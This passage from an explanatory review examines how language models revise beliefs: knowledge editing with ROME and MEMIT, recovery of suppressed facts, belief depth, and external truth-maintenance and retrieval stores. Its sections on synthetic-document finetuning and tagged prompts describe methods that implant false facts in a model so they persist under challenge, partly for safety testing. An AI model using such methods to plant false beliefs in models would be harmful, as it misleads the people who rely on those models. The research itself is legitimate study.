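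This kind of scoring also requires the model's prior, and a model may have more than one. With no rate supplied, Llama-3.1-8B's reported estimates were as hard to shift as if they were already based on 887 observations. When the model instead continued the sequence of outcomes, its predictions shifted as if they were based on only 14. The same revision could therefore count as too large or too small, depending on which prior the researchers used.

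## Does editing a fact change what a model believes?

Suppose the clinic discovers that its finetuned model learned the wrong note and now outputs that the patient isn't allergic to penicillin. Putting a correction in every prompt would be tedious, and retraining the whole model would take a lot of compute. *Knowledge editing* changes a trained model so that it gives a new answer on one chosen fact and leaves the rest alone. Existing methods are good at changing the answer to the question the editor had in mind, but much less reliable at changing other answers that depend on it. The most successful method trains the model on thousands of documents that spell out many of the consequences of the new fact.

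### What an edit should do

Researchers usually judge an edit by four tests, each of which resembles a principle of belief revision:

| Test | What the edited model should do | Closest principle |
|---|---|---|
| efficacy | give the new answer to the edited question | Success |
| paraphrase | give it however someone words the question | Extensionality |
| locality | keep its answers to unrelated questions | minimal change |
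| implied facts | change the answers that depend on the edited fact | Closure |

The clinic's model should report the allergy, report it in any wording, still give the blood group as O, and recommend erythromycin.

The criteria for editing match the AGM postulates only loosely. Locality is closer to Parikh's extra requirement about unrelated beliefs than to any AGM postulate. Closure covers only what follows logically, while an editor usually wants the probable consequences to change too. Success suits editing better than it suits reading web pages, because whoever orders an edit has already decided to accept the new fact.

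### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact

*Locate-and-edit* methods look for the weights that store a fact and rewrite them. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced the best-known one, ROME (rank-one model editing), in 2022. It treats the MLP in one layer as a lookup table. The first half of the MLP turns a token's list of numbers into a *key*. A grid of weights, W, then multiplies the key to produce a *value*, which the layer adds to the residual stream. For example, the value at the last token of "Space Needle" helps later layers produce "Seattle".

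To move the Space Needle to London, ROME takes these steps:

1. Choose an early layer whose MLP strongly affects the answer, using a form of activation patching.
2. Record the key, *k*, at the last token of "Space Needle".
3. Search for a value, *v*, that makes the model answer "London".
4. Change W so that it turns *k* into *v* and disturbs other keys as little as possible.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write the last step as a constrained problem. Let K₀ be a large sample of existing keys, V₀ their values and Δ the change to the weights:

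minimise ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖², subject to (W + Δ)*k* = *v*

If W already maps K₀ to V₀, the solution is

Δ = (*v* − W*k*) *k*ᵀC⁻¹ / (*k*ᵀC⁻¹*k*), where C = K₀K₀ᵀ

The matrix Δ has *rank one* because it is a single column, *v* − W*k*, multiplied by a single row. The value for another key, *k′*, therefore changes by the same column, scaled by *k*ᵀC⁻¹*k′* / (*k*ᵀC⁻¹*k*). Suppose keys have two numbers, C is the identity matrix and *k* is (2, 1). The value for the key (−1, 2) doesn't change, while the key (1, 2) gets 80% of the change. This is wanted if (1, 2) comes from a rewording of the same question, but it damages an unrelated fact if (1, 2) comes from a question about a different tower.

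MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues published in 2023, edits thousands of facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. It replaces ROME's strict constraint with a compromise. With the new keys in K₁ and the new values in V₁, it minimises

λ₁‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

and the solution is

Δ = λ₁RK₁ᵀ(λ₁K₁K₁ᵀ + λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the new facts and the old ones. As λ₁ grows, the method enforces the new facts exactly, as ROME does. As λ₂ grows, it restricts the change to directions that don't affect the outputs for the old keys, as the later method AlphaEdit does.

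If someone requests two contradictory edits with the same key *k* but different values, *v₁* and *v₂*, ROME's constraints have no solution. MEMIT's formula moves the layer's output toward the average of *v₁* and *v₂*. The layer would then output a blend of "allergic" and "not allergic", without recording that two notes disagree.

### Consequences that don't follow

Editing one fact should often change a model's other answers too, and researchers call these changes *ripple effects*. It was already well known that editing methods handled them poorly by 2024, when Roi Cohen and colleagues published a benchmark for them. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edit that moves France's capital from Paris to Lyon. The edited model may complete "The capital of France is" with "Lyon" but still answer related questions as if the capital were Paris.

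ROME's formula gives little reason to expect that an edit making Lyon the capital of France will also work in reverse. The edit applies to the key for "France", but asking which country Lyon is the capital of will probably produce a very different key, so the MLP will return nearly the same value as before. An agent that believed the new fact would see that this question and "What is the capital of France?" are about the same thing, but the edit changes the lookup only for the question about France.

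### Is the old fact still there?

Holmov and colleagues tested whether the old answer remains in a model after an edit. They trained a *mask*, a grid of ones and zeros that keeps or deletes each weight in an edited matrix. They used one mask for thousands of different edits and trained it to bring back the original answers, with penalties for deleting many weights or changing the model's other predictions. They then applied the same mask to edits it hadn't been trained on, and counted an edit as reversed if the model again gave the original answer a higher probability than the new one.

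| Method and model | Weights deleted in the masked layer | Unseen edits reversed | Top prediction same as before editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the original answer at most 7% of the time. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts without erasing them. In GPT-2 XL, the layer ROME edited added about 35 times as much to the new answer's score as it normally adds to an original answer's. Attention heads in later layers then picked up this signal and overrode the old answer. The mask removed most of the effect.

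There is good evidence that the old facts survive. The mask is a fixed pattern of zeros, so it can't contain the answers to 1,700 questions it wasn't trained on, and the rest of the model must supply most of them. The mask could have learned general tendencies, such as favouring common answers, because the training and test edits covered the same ten kinds of fact. But it also reversed 77% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2 when tested on ten new kinds of fact.

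The evidence for a single mechanism behind all edits is weaker. Over 90% of edits could also be reversed without a trained mask, by deleting the 30% of weights that the edit had changed most, so edits may simply be fragile. Holmov and colleagues also applied the mask while ROME was making new edits, and ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They take this to show that edits need the masked weights, but deleting any tenth of the matrix might hinder ROME. A random mask of the same size would test this. The amplified signal was also far smaller at the edited layer in LLaMA-3.2 than in GPT-2 XL.

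A surviving trace of the old fact doesn't prove that an edit failed to change a belief. A woman who learns that her childhood diagnosis was wrong can still remember the diagnosis without believing it. The trace matters if it still influences answers that should have changed, as may happen with ripple effects. It also matters for secrecy, because anyone who has the weights may be able to recover a fact that an editor meant to remove.

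### How deep does an implanted belief go?

A test of the edited question alone can't distinguish a new belief from a new reflex. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured *belief depth*, which has three parts:

- *Generality*: the model uses the fact in tasks that depend on it only indirectly.
- *Robustness*: the model keeps to the fact when it thinks for longer or when someone challenges it.
- *Internal similarity*: the model's activations for the fact resemble its activations for statements it learned as true.

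They implanted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, at four levels of plausibility:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| false but conceivable event before that date | the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
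| blatant falsehood | gravity follows an inverse cube law |

To measure generality for the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To measure robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find the error in a text that assumed the claim was true, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

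They compared three ways of implanting a fact. For prompting, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the most effective one. For locate-and-edit, they split each false story into single-sentence claims and applied AlphaEdit to them. For synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, including news articles and textbook passages, as they did when testing the effect of credible sources. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a tag at the start of each generated document. Without these two measures, the model tended to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

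| Method | Generality | Robustness | Internal similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| system prompt | good, except for blatant falsehoods | poor | poor |
| AlphaEdit | poor | poor | poor |
| synthetic documents | good, but weaker for blatant falsehoods | good, except for some blatant falsehoods | good, except for blatant falsehoods |

Document training clearly worked best. When challenged, the trained models often argued for the invented story, citing its details. Belief in blatant falsehoods was brittle, though. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. That model didn't believe the law, if belief requires consistent answers across tasks.

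The comparison is somewhat unfair because AlphaEdit's developers designed it for short claims about a subject, not for stories several paragraphs long. The documents also supplied background, supporting reasons and likely implications, so good generality doesn't prove that the model worked out all the consequences itself. Some of its inferences do seem to go beyond what the documents were likely to cover. For example, a model trained on the gravity claim changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Slocum and colleagues found that much of the generality came from the variety of the documents, since training on paraphrases of one description worked less well.

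Robustness also isn't always desirable. A model that defends a false baking temperature for four turns has a deep belief, but a rational agent would give up that belief when shown good evidence. A clinic that might later find a mistake in its own correction would want the edited belief to be easy to revise.

### Can a prompt do the same job?

Document training needs a new training run for each set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that believes any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. They want such models for safety testing, where researchers may need to see how a model behaves when it believes something false about its situation.

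They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in the tags before each document. They then gave it new false facts that it hadn't trained on. Their *belief rate* is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tags or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it rose with the number of facts in training:

| Facts in training | Belief rate on new facts |
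|---|---|
| none (the original model) | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 |

Part of the rise comes from counting any mention of the source as a failure. In a separate test, the original model acted on the tagged fact in 30% of responses, but it did so without citing the prompt in only 8% of responses. A careful doctor would also attribute a claim to its source, so a clinic should want a low score on this measure.

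The new beliefs were also shallower than those from training on one fact. They were weaker when questions presupposed the truth, and the model abandoned them more often when a user pushed back twice. Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt. The belief rate rose further and matched that of ordinary document training on some tests. But as they acknowledge, the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the tags.

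They looked for hidden doubts by using a *Jacobian lens*, a refinement of the logit lens, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" showed up in the middle layers. The signal was strong when the original model read a false fact, and near zero when the trained model read the same fact in the tags. This suggests that the trained model wasn't internally marking the fact as false, though the lens could miss doubts that don't correspond to single words. Models trained on a single false fact also got worse at telling real people and places from invented ones, while the model trained on many facts kept most of this ability.

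### What would a rational model do after an edit?

To test implied facts, researchers must decide what should follow from an edit. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody has defined this well enough. The preprint lists 12 open problems, and the published version lists 13.

Some of the problems are old ones from philosophy. Suppose an editor tells a model that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, Canadian, or from some third country, and logic alone doesn't determine which. AGM would need an externally supplied ordering of possible worlds, which an editing request doesn't include. More extreme edits are even harder. If the moon were made of cheese, the Apollo astronauts might have brought back cheese and lied about it, or the samples might have been fake, and no benchmark can supply a correct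 answer.

An edit request such as "The Space Needle is in London" includes no source or supporting evidence, which gives a model no basis for deciding whether to accept it. Most benchmarks also replace true facts with false ones, although users mainly need to correct errors. Hase and colleagues found earlier that correcting a model's mistakes is harder than introducing false beliefs.

When a belief is a matter of degree, it can be unclear what an edit should change. A model can express 80% confidence in an album title by giving that title a probability of 0.8, or by writing "I am 80% sure" with a probability of 1. Raising the title's probability to 0.95 may leave the model's written statements of confidence unchanged.

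To get a standard that they could calculate exactly, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They trained a small model with 83 million parameters on 204 million tokens of simple sentences about it. Some facts depended on others. A person's place of education, for instance, affected their probable occupation. They gave the same sentences to a Bayesian agent, which started by treating every answer as equally likely and then counted how often each one appeared:

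P(answer) = (1 + times seen) / (number of possible answers + total observations)

The agent treated an edit as extra observations, either 1,000 or just enough to give the new answer a probability of at least 0.95. To predict a person's occupation, it averaged over the places where the person might have studied. Suppose 60% of graduates from the new university are politicians, compared with 2% from the old one, and the person must have attended one of the two. If the agent's credence in the new university is 0.95 after the edit, its credence that the person is a politician should be 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.57.

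These results are for the edits that should have changed a dependent fact:

| Question | Right before the edit | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| the edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| the dependent fact about the same person | 97% | 1% |
| the same kind of fact about someone else | 91% | 90% |

These edits were almost perfect by the usual tests of efficacy and locality, but the model apparently kept its old answers about facts that depended on the edited ones nearly every time. For example, when an edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, her most probable occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make that inference.

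The 1% result is harsh partly because of how the artificial world works. A person's occupation there depends only on their place of education and chance, so the Bayesian agent ignores sentences that directly state the occupation. In ordinary life, someone with good evidence that Coates was a producer would still believe it after learning that she had attended a different university. The model was also tiny, and even before the edits it hadn't learned what "not" means. The probabilities it gave to a sentence and its denial should have added up to 1, but the total was off by 0.22 on average. The experiment is evidence that an edited model can score well on efficacy and locality while completely failing to draw consequences, but it is weaker evidence of how large models behave.

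### Does the model have beliefs to edit?

The editing method might cause the poor results on implied facts, or the model might have had no single belief to edit. Hase and colleagues describe three views of what a language model is.

If a model is like an *agent*, it has one set of beliefs that aims at the truth. Pretraining alone gives little reason to expect this, because the text comes from millions of authors who contradict each other. But developers then train chatbots with human ratings that reward true and consistent answers, and some philosophers argue that this is enough for beliefs. If the model does have such beliefs, an edit to one should have consequences throughout its answers.

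Jacob Andreas and others see a model as a *simulator* of agents. On this view, the model predicts what a particular kind of author would write, and only the simulated author has beliefs. An edit might then change what one simulated author claims without changing what the others claim. This view fits well with the model that used the inverse cube law in physics problems but rejected it when reviewing a text, since it may have been simulating a student in one case and a sceptical reviewer in the other.

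On the third view, a model is a database, which has no aim of being consistent. If it returns two incompatible answers, the people who filled it are at fault. This fits the way ROME works, but the owner of a real database can delete a row and check that it's gone. The surviving facts in the shared-mask study suggest that the owner of a model can't be sure of doing the same.

Slocum and colleagues' results count against a pure version of the simulator view, at least for plausible facts. The same belief appeared in code, estimates and arguments, and it persisted when the model was told to ignore the training. A defender could reply that the documents changed every author the model simulates, but then the two views predict nearly the same answers. The gravity case still shows that a model can act like an agent when the topic is Roman concrete and like a simulator when the topic is physics. Asking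 which facts a particular model treats consistently may be more useful than asking whether models have beliefs in general.

Even a model with beliefs might have no procedure for revising them. Hase and colleagues point out that models are pretrained on a fixed collection of text, and that nothing in this training requires them to learn how new information should change old conclusions. A few training steps that make "London" more probable after "The Space Needle is in" therefore don't necessarily cause anything like belief revision. They do mention one hopeful finding, by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, that models can learn to trust reliable sources more. This suggests that training can teach some habits of revision.

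### One edit after another

A clinic would need to correct its model every week, and each new edit can damage earlier ones. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 20 invented facts, one at a time, such as that a metal called zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. They taught each fact either by repeating it in two fixed formats or by using 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 when trained with repetition and 46% when trained with varied examples.

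The damage depended on how they trained the later facts. In another experiment, they trained one fact, followed it with ten others, and tested the first:

| Training for the first fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Training on varied examples therefore didn't protect a fact from later training by repetition. When the model could no longer answer any question about a fact it had learned by repetition, 69% of its wrong answers included content from a later fact. An AGM agent also favours the latest information, but it wouldn't answer a question about zorvathine with a fact about something else. Repetition also changed the weights more than varied examples did, so part of the difference may come from the size of the updates rather than their content.

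Forgotten facts often left a trace in the model's probabilities, so some of the loss may be a failure to connect stored facts with the questions asked. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in newly learned facts and reduced it with a little extra training. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B memorise pairs of names joined by a meaningless symbol, such as a person and that person's mother. The model then answered 36% of ordinary-language questions about the pairs correctly. After one round of training on half the pairs with a single ordinary wording, it got 76% right on pairs it hadn't practised in that wording.

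Locate-and-edit methods can fail over long sequences of edits. Liu and colleagues applied 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B one at a time, and both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000. The edits stopped working and the model's general language ability collapsed. MEMIT could, however, handle all 10,000 in a single batch. When it makes edits one at a time, its formula protects the model's original keys but not the keys of earlier edits. Liu and colleagues proved that the size of the weights can then grow in proportion to the number of edits. AlphaEdit also protects earlier edits, which limits the worst-case growth to logarithmic.

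Their own method keeps running totals of the keys and values from all previous edits, so that in a single layer, editing in steps gives the same weights as making all the edits in one batch. This puts a fixed limit on the growth. After 10,000 edits on a standard dataset of false facts, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer 91% of the time, and its score on a test of general knowledge had barely changed. But it gave the new answer only 49% of the time when the question was reworded, and kept its original answer only 9% of the time on questions the edits should not have affected. That last figure had already fallen to 11% after 1,000 edits, so the method prevents collapse but does not keep edits local.

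Matching a batch also makes the order of the edits irrelevant. That helps when the edits concern different facts, but not when a later edit should replace an earlier one. Suppose a developer changes the football world champions to Argentina and later to Spain. If both edits have the same key, the formula's target is an average of the two values, as in belief merging, which treats sources symmetrically. To update the fact instead, the developer would need a record of the first edit and would have to subtract it from the running totals.

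### Keeping the old answer with its date

The developer wants the model to give "Spain" as the current answer but still give "Argentina" for 2024. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, point out that editing methods mostly overwrite a model's current belief without preserving the past one. Their benchmark includes the title of world's richest person, which passed between Elon Musk, Bernard Arnault and Jeff Bezos in the first half of 2024. A model that stores only the current holder can't answer who held the title at a given point that year. Overwriting the old holder treats a change as a correction, which is the mistake that Katsuno and Mendelzon's distinction between revision and update was meant to prevent.

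Whether a model can remember what was true at different times depends partly on the order of its training data. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) trained small models on yearly records of at least 25,000 invented people from 2000 to 2024, with some attributes, such as employers, changing over time. Models trained on each person's records in chronological order answered well for the latest period but could no longer answer for earlier years, while models trained on the same records in random order could answer for every period.

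A person's employer rarely changes from one year to the next, so a model trained on records in chronological order can predict the employer from recent records and almost ignore the year. When the records are in random order, one from 2005 may come just before one from 2020 with a different employer, so the model has to learn to use the year.

However, the models that remembered more were slower to update. Those trained in chronological order needed 27–58% fewer training steps to learn a new fact. Zhao and Zhu predict the number of steps with this formula:

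steps = D₀ / (η × A × ‖g₀‖₁)

D₀ is how far the new answer's log-probability starts below that of its strongest rival. The learning rate is η, ‖g₀‖₁ is the size of the first adjustment in training, and A is a constant fitted once for all the models. The correlation between the predicted and actual numbers was 0.91. The models trained in chronological order were faster mainly because their first adjustments were about 2.5 times as large on average.

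Zhao and Zhu got most of both benefits by shuffling the older records and keeping the recent ones in sequence. The resulting model answered well about both past and present, and needed 16–44% fewer steps to update than one trained on fully shuffled records. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit also took less computation to apply to this model and did less damage. A similar stage of extra training raised accuracy on current facts from 42% to 98% in Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary pretrained model.

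But Zhao and Zhu measured that damage on facts about other people. A clinic would also need to know whether editing a patient's current allergy status changes the model's answer about the same patient in 1994.

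## How can a system keep and use contradictory evidence reliably?

A clinic that doesn't want to rely on edited weights can keep its notes in a separate program and use the language model only to interpret questions and word the answers. The program must also store its reasons for each conclusion and for setting any note aside. If a note turns out to be wrong, the program needs those reasons to find every conclusion that relied on it and restore any note set aside because of it. Programmers worked out how to do this in the 1970s.

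### Recording the reasons for each belief

A *truth maintenance system* (TMS) stores each belief with its *justifications*, the other beliefs from which a program derived it. Doyle (1977) showed in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* that a program can use these records to trace any belief back to its assumptions. When someone withdraws an assumption, the program updates only the beliefs that depend on it. It marks the beliefs it currently accepts IN and the others OUT, but keeps both.

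Suppose the clinic's newer note, not-A, again turns out in March to belong in another patient's file. A TMS would handle it like this:

1. In January, the clinic enters its four notes. The program derives E and records A and A→E as its justification.
2. The program finds both A and not-A IN and traces the contradiction to the two notes. The clinic's policy is to prefer newer notes, so the program marks A OUT and records not-A as the reason.
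3. E has lost its only justification, so it goes OUT too. B doesn't depend on A and stays IN.
4. In March, the clinic withdraws not-A. Nothing now keeps A OUT, so A comes back IN, and E comes back with it.

The records also save work in step 2. Simpler programs undid their most recent assumption first, which might have been the blood group.

### Keeping several views of the patient

A TMS of this kind holds one view of the patient at a time. *An assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) introduced a version, the ATMS, that keeps every consistent view available. It gives each sentence a *label*, which lists the smallest consistent sets of assumptions that imply the sentence. If notes 1 to 4 state A, not-A, A→E and B, the labels are:

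| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| A | {1} |
| not-A | {2} |
| E | {1, 3} |
| B | {4} |

The program also records {1, 2} as a *nogood*, a set that leads to a contradiction. The largest sets it can then use are {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}, which are the maximal consistent subsets in Rescher and Manor's method.

According to lecture slides from TU Wien's *Foundations of Data and Knowledge-based Systems*, each set in a correct label must be consistent, imply the sentence and contain no unnecessary notes. The label must also be complete, meaning that any consistent set of notes that implies the sentence includes at least one of the listed sets. If a pharmacist adds note 5, which prescribes erythromycin for an unrelated reason, the label for E becomes {1, 3}, {5}. A doctor can then see that the prescription no longer depends on the disputed allergy.

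When the clinic withdraws note 2 in March, the ATMS stops using sets that contain note 2 and finds from the label that E holds in {1, 3, 4}, without having to recalculate anything. Even in January, a doctor could have used it to see that E follows if note 1 is right but not if note 2 is.

But labels, like lists of minimal conflicts, can get very long. A conclusion that depends on ten claims, each supported by either of two notes, has 1,024 sets in its label. *CATMS* (1991) reduces the length by compressing a whole label into a single assumption, but answering a question can then take more work.

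*An Assumption-Based TMS* explains that a separate problem solver draws the inferences and the TMS records them, so neither kind of TMS does any medical reasoning. If the problem solver never infers that two notes conflict, the TMS will keep both.

### What an implementation still needs

Almeida and Casals propose specifying a belief revision system with AGM and implementing it with a truth maintenance system (TMS). To carry out kernel contraction, for example, a TMS can trace every derivation of an unwanted sentence to its assumptions. It then has to discard any set of assumptions that contains a smaller set sufficient to derive the sentence, because recorded derivations may include unnecessary steps.

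Choosing which assumption to drop is harder, because a justification shows how a program reached a belief but not how far to trust it. One suggestion is to treat beliefs with more or stronger justifications as more entrenched, meaning harder to remove. Counting justifications would be a mistake in a clinical system if hospitals copy each other's records, because every copy would entrench the claim further without adding new evidence. Other options are to ask users for a ranking of beliefs, learn one from data, or use rules from the field.

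They also describe how an ATMS can carry out AGM revision by treating new information as an assumption. As described, this doesn't guarantee that the agent accepts the new information, because some consistent sets of assumptions leave it out. To satisfy the Success postulate, the program would have to consider only the sets that include it. A system that reads web pages may be better off without that restriction.

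In their roadmap, Almeida and Casals ask developers to decide which AGM postulates an application needs and which it can relax for speed. The system then needs a way to store beliefs that supports quick updates and sound revision, and a connection to the rest of the software. Almeida and Casals expect truth maintenance to suit data with sparse dependencies and frequent small changes, which describes patient files well. General-purpose logic solvers may be faster when most beliefs depend on each other. Almeida and Casals found no systematic comparison of the two approaches and call for one that includes noisy and adversarial data.

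### A language model as a source of truth values

A TMS can use only the facts that people or other programs enter. Language models contain a lot of medical knowledge, so they could catch errors that contradict nothing else in the file. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) connects a language model to a paraconsistent reasoner. For each simple claim, the software asks the model in separate prompts whether it can verify the claim and whether it can refute it. The software repeats each prompt several times and takes the majority answer. The two majority answers together determine which of FDE's four values the claim gets, with verification replacing assertion and refutation replacing denial. The reasoner uses a related logic called AC.

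Each prompt also has a third possible outcome, for garbled replies and timeouts, which never occurred in the main experiments. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the software stores the first result for each claim and reuses it.

Allen and colleagues prove that the reasoner is *sound*, meaning that whatever it proves follows from its premises, and *complete*, meaning that it can prove everything that follows. Once stored, the model's answers form a table of truth values for simple claims. Earlier theorems about AC hold for every possible table, so they hold for any table a language model could produce, including one full of mistakes. If the model wrongly verifies that a drug is safe, the reasoner can validly derive dangerous advice.

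The evaluation of the model's answers used 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Half the answers were wrong. The method was compared with a single prompt that asked whether the answer was true or false. The scores are macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages the results for true and false answers. A perfect score is 1.

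| Benchmark and models | One prompt | Verify and refute | Share given a verdict by verify and refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, larger models | 0.633 | 0.699 | 59% |
| GPQA, smaller models | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50% |
| SimpleQA, larger models | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58% |
| SimpleQA, smaller models | 0.570 | 0.624 | 50% |

The scores for the paired prompts count only the cases classified as true or false, while the single prompt had to classify every case. Some of the improvement probably comes from skipping hard cases, so a fairer baseline would be allowed to skip as many. The paired prompts used about twice as many tokens and took 2.6 to 3 times as long. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also much less capable than current ones.

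"Both" and "neither" probably don't separate conflict from ignorance reliably. On SimpleQA, the GPT models both verified and refuted 59% of the answers and did neither for very few. The Claude models did both for about 20% and neither for 30%. Allen and colleagues take "both" as a sign that a model's knowledge is contradictory, but these differences may be due more to how the models respond to prompts. The refutation prompt told them to build a case that the answer was wrong, and a model that follows this instruction can do that for almost any claim.

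### Ninety-two contradictions about medicines

For a medical demonstration, Allen and colleagues gave the reasoner 28 rules and 200 facts about drugs. They made some rules false on purpose, such as one stating that benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) are not addictive. The reasoner derived 712 further statements, and GPT-4o checked each one. The system found 92 gluts, which are claims that the rules supported and GPT-4o refuted. These gluts included claims that each of 25 opioids was non-addictive. Despite the contradictions, the reasoner could still use the undisputed statements.

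The run took under 13 minutes, almost all of it spent waiting for the language model. Deriving the 712 statements took 6 milliseconds, and checking them took 4,272 model calls.

When the system evaluated the claim that aspirin is safe for the heart, GPT-4o neither verified nor refuted it. Allen and colleagues explain that low doses protect some people's hearts but carry a risk of bleeding in others. This is evidence both for and against the claim, so by Belnap's definitions its value should have been "both".

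This method is promising for textbook errors like the ones they planted. It can't settle the clinic's dispute, because GPT-4o has no information about a private patient unless the software puts the notes into the prompt. The system can discard a stored answer and query the model again, but it has no procedure for resolving a glut. Allen and colleagues regard a glut as a legitimate state rather than an error to repair.

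### Checking a claim against its negation

A cheaper check needs no separate reasoner. In *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a model reads some premises and classifies a claim as true, false or unknown. If the premises are consistent, a claim is true exactly when its negation is false, so the method compares the model's answers to both:

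1. Ask about the claim and, separately, about its negation. If one is true and the other false, accept the result.
2. If either answer is "unknown", ask that question again. If only one firm answer results, use it for both.
3. If both are still unknown, ask whether the claim follows, yes or no, and then whether its negation follows. Accept a single "yes". If both answers are "yes" or both are "no", answer "unknown".
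4. If the model gave firm answers that contradict each other, use another prompt to pick one.

On 204 logic problems, this method raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 63.7% to 68.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 42.2% to 49.0%, using an average of 4.4 and 4.9 calls per problem, respectively. The low starting scores partly reflect a strict prompt that allowed no written reasoning. Most of the improvement came from answerable problems that the models had first called unknown. Claude also gave firm answers to more questions that the premises didn't settle, 21 instead of 13. Huang and colleagues did not test whether repeated attempts at the original question, with the same number of calls, would have worked as well.

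The method would handle the clinic's notes badly. A model that reads them correctly should report that both "allergic" and "not allergic" follow from them. Since the method assumes consistent premises, it would treat this pair as a mistake and choose one of the two in step 4. When the model answers "yes" to both, the method abstains only if the model first labeled both claims unknown. A clinic could keep the first step and treat two "true" answers as a warning that its notes conflict.

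### Edited weights or an external store?

The main alternative to changing a model's weights is retrieval, in which software fetches relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) kept edits in an explicit memory outside the model, and reported that existing editors often failed completely after many edits. In *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, Pinter and Elhadad (2023) argued more broadly that developers shouldn't rely on editing to correct factual errors. They thought retrieval had a better-defined purpose because it separates the store of facts from the model's command of language. They also favoured methods that tie each statement to its source.

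The need to track sources and dates is another reason to keep evidence in a store rather than in a model's weights. A clinic can look up who wrote a stored note, correct its date, or withdraw it and check that it's gone. It can't do any of this with a fact edited into the weights, and such an edit often fails to change the answers that depend on that fact.

Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches on changing facts, such as who is the world's richest person. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which had no training data from 2024 or later:

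| Method | Before 2024 | One fact from 2024–25 | Several dates | Several sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no update | 46% | 11% | 1% | 2% |
| ROME | 11% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 25% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| finetuning | 35% | 71% | 4% | 10% |
| ordinary retrieval | 11% | 80% | 40% | 17% |
| Chronos | 50% | 92% | 64% | 61% |

Retrieval was far better than ROME or MEMIT on new facts, but it damaged answers about the past as much as ROME did. The store held only facts from 2024 and 2025. For a question about the richest person in 2014, the software could fetch only newer names, and the model often no longer answered correctly. This supports the main objection to retrieval, that it moves the conflict into the prompt. The old fact remains in the weights, and the model still has to choose between it and the retrieved document.

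Chronos, the researchers' own system, handles dates explicitly. It ranks each stored fact by this score:

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × e^(−Δ/τ)

Similarity measures how closely the fact matches the question, and Δ is how far its date falls outside the period the question is about. The constant τ controls how quickly a fact loses relevance as Δ grows, and α balances similarity against closeness in time. Chronos then arranges the facts on a timeline and prompts the model to add older events from its memory.

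That last step accounted for most of the recovery on older questions. Without it, GPT-4o's accuracy on them fell from 64% to 6%, while removing the date-based ranking lowered accuracy only to 62%. So the model did better when it wrote its own knowledge next to the retrieved facts, where it could compare their dates. However, the test favours retrieval because the researchers wrote the questions about recent events from the same facts they put in the store. The test also included no rival sources making false claims.

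Editing still has one practical advantage over retrieval, because an edited model works in existing software without further changes (*K-Edit*, 2025). Retrieval needs a database and sometimes several model calls per question, which slows answers and can affect the model's behaviour on other tasks.

### From the clinic's notes to an answer

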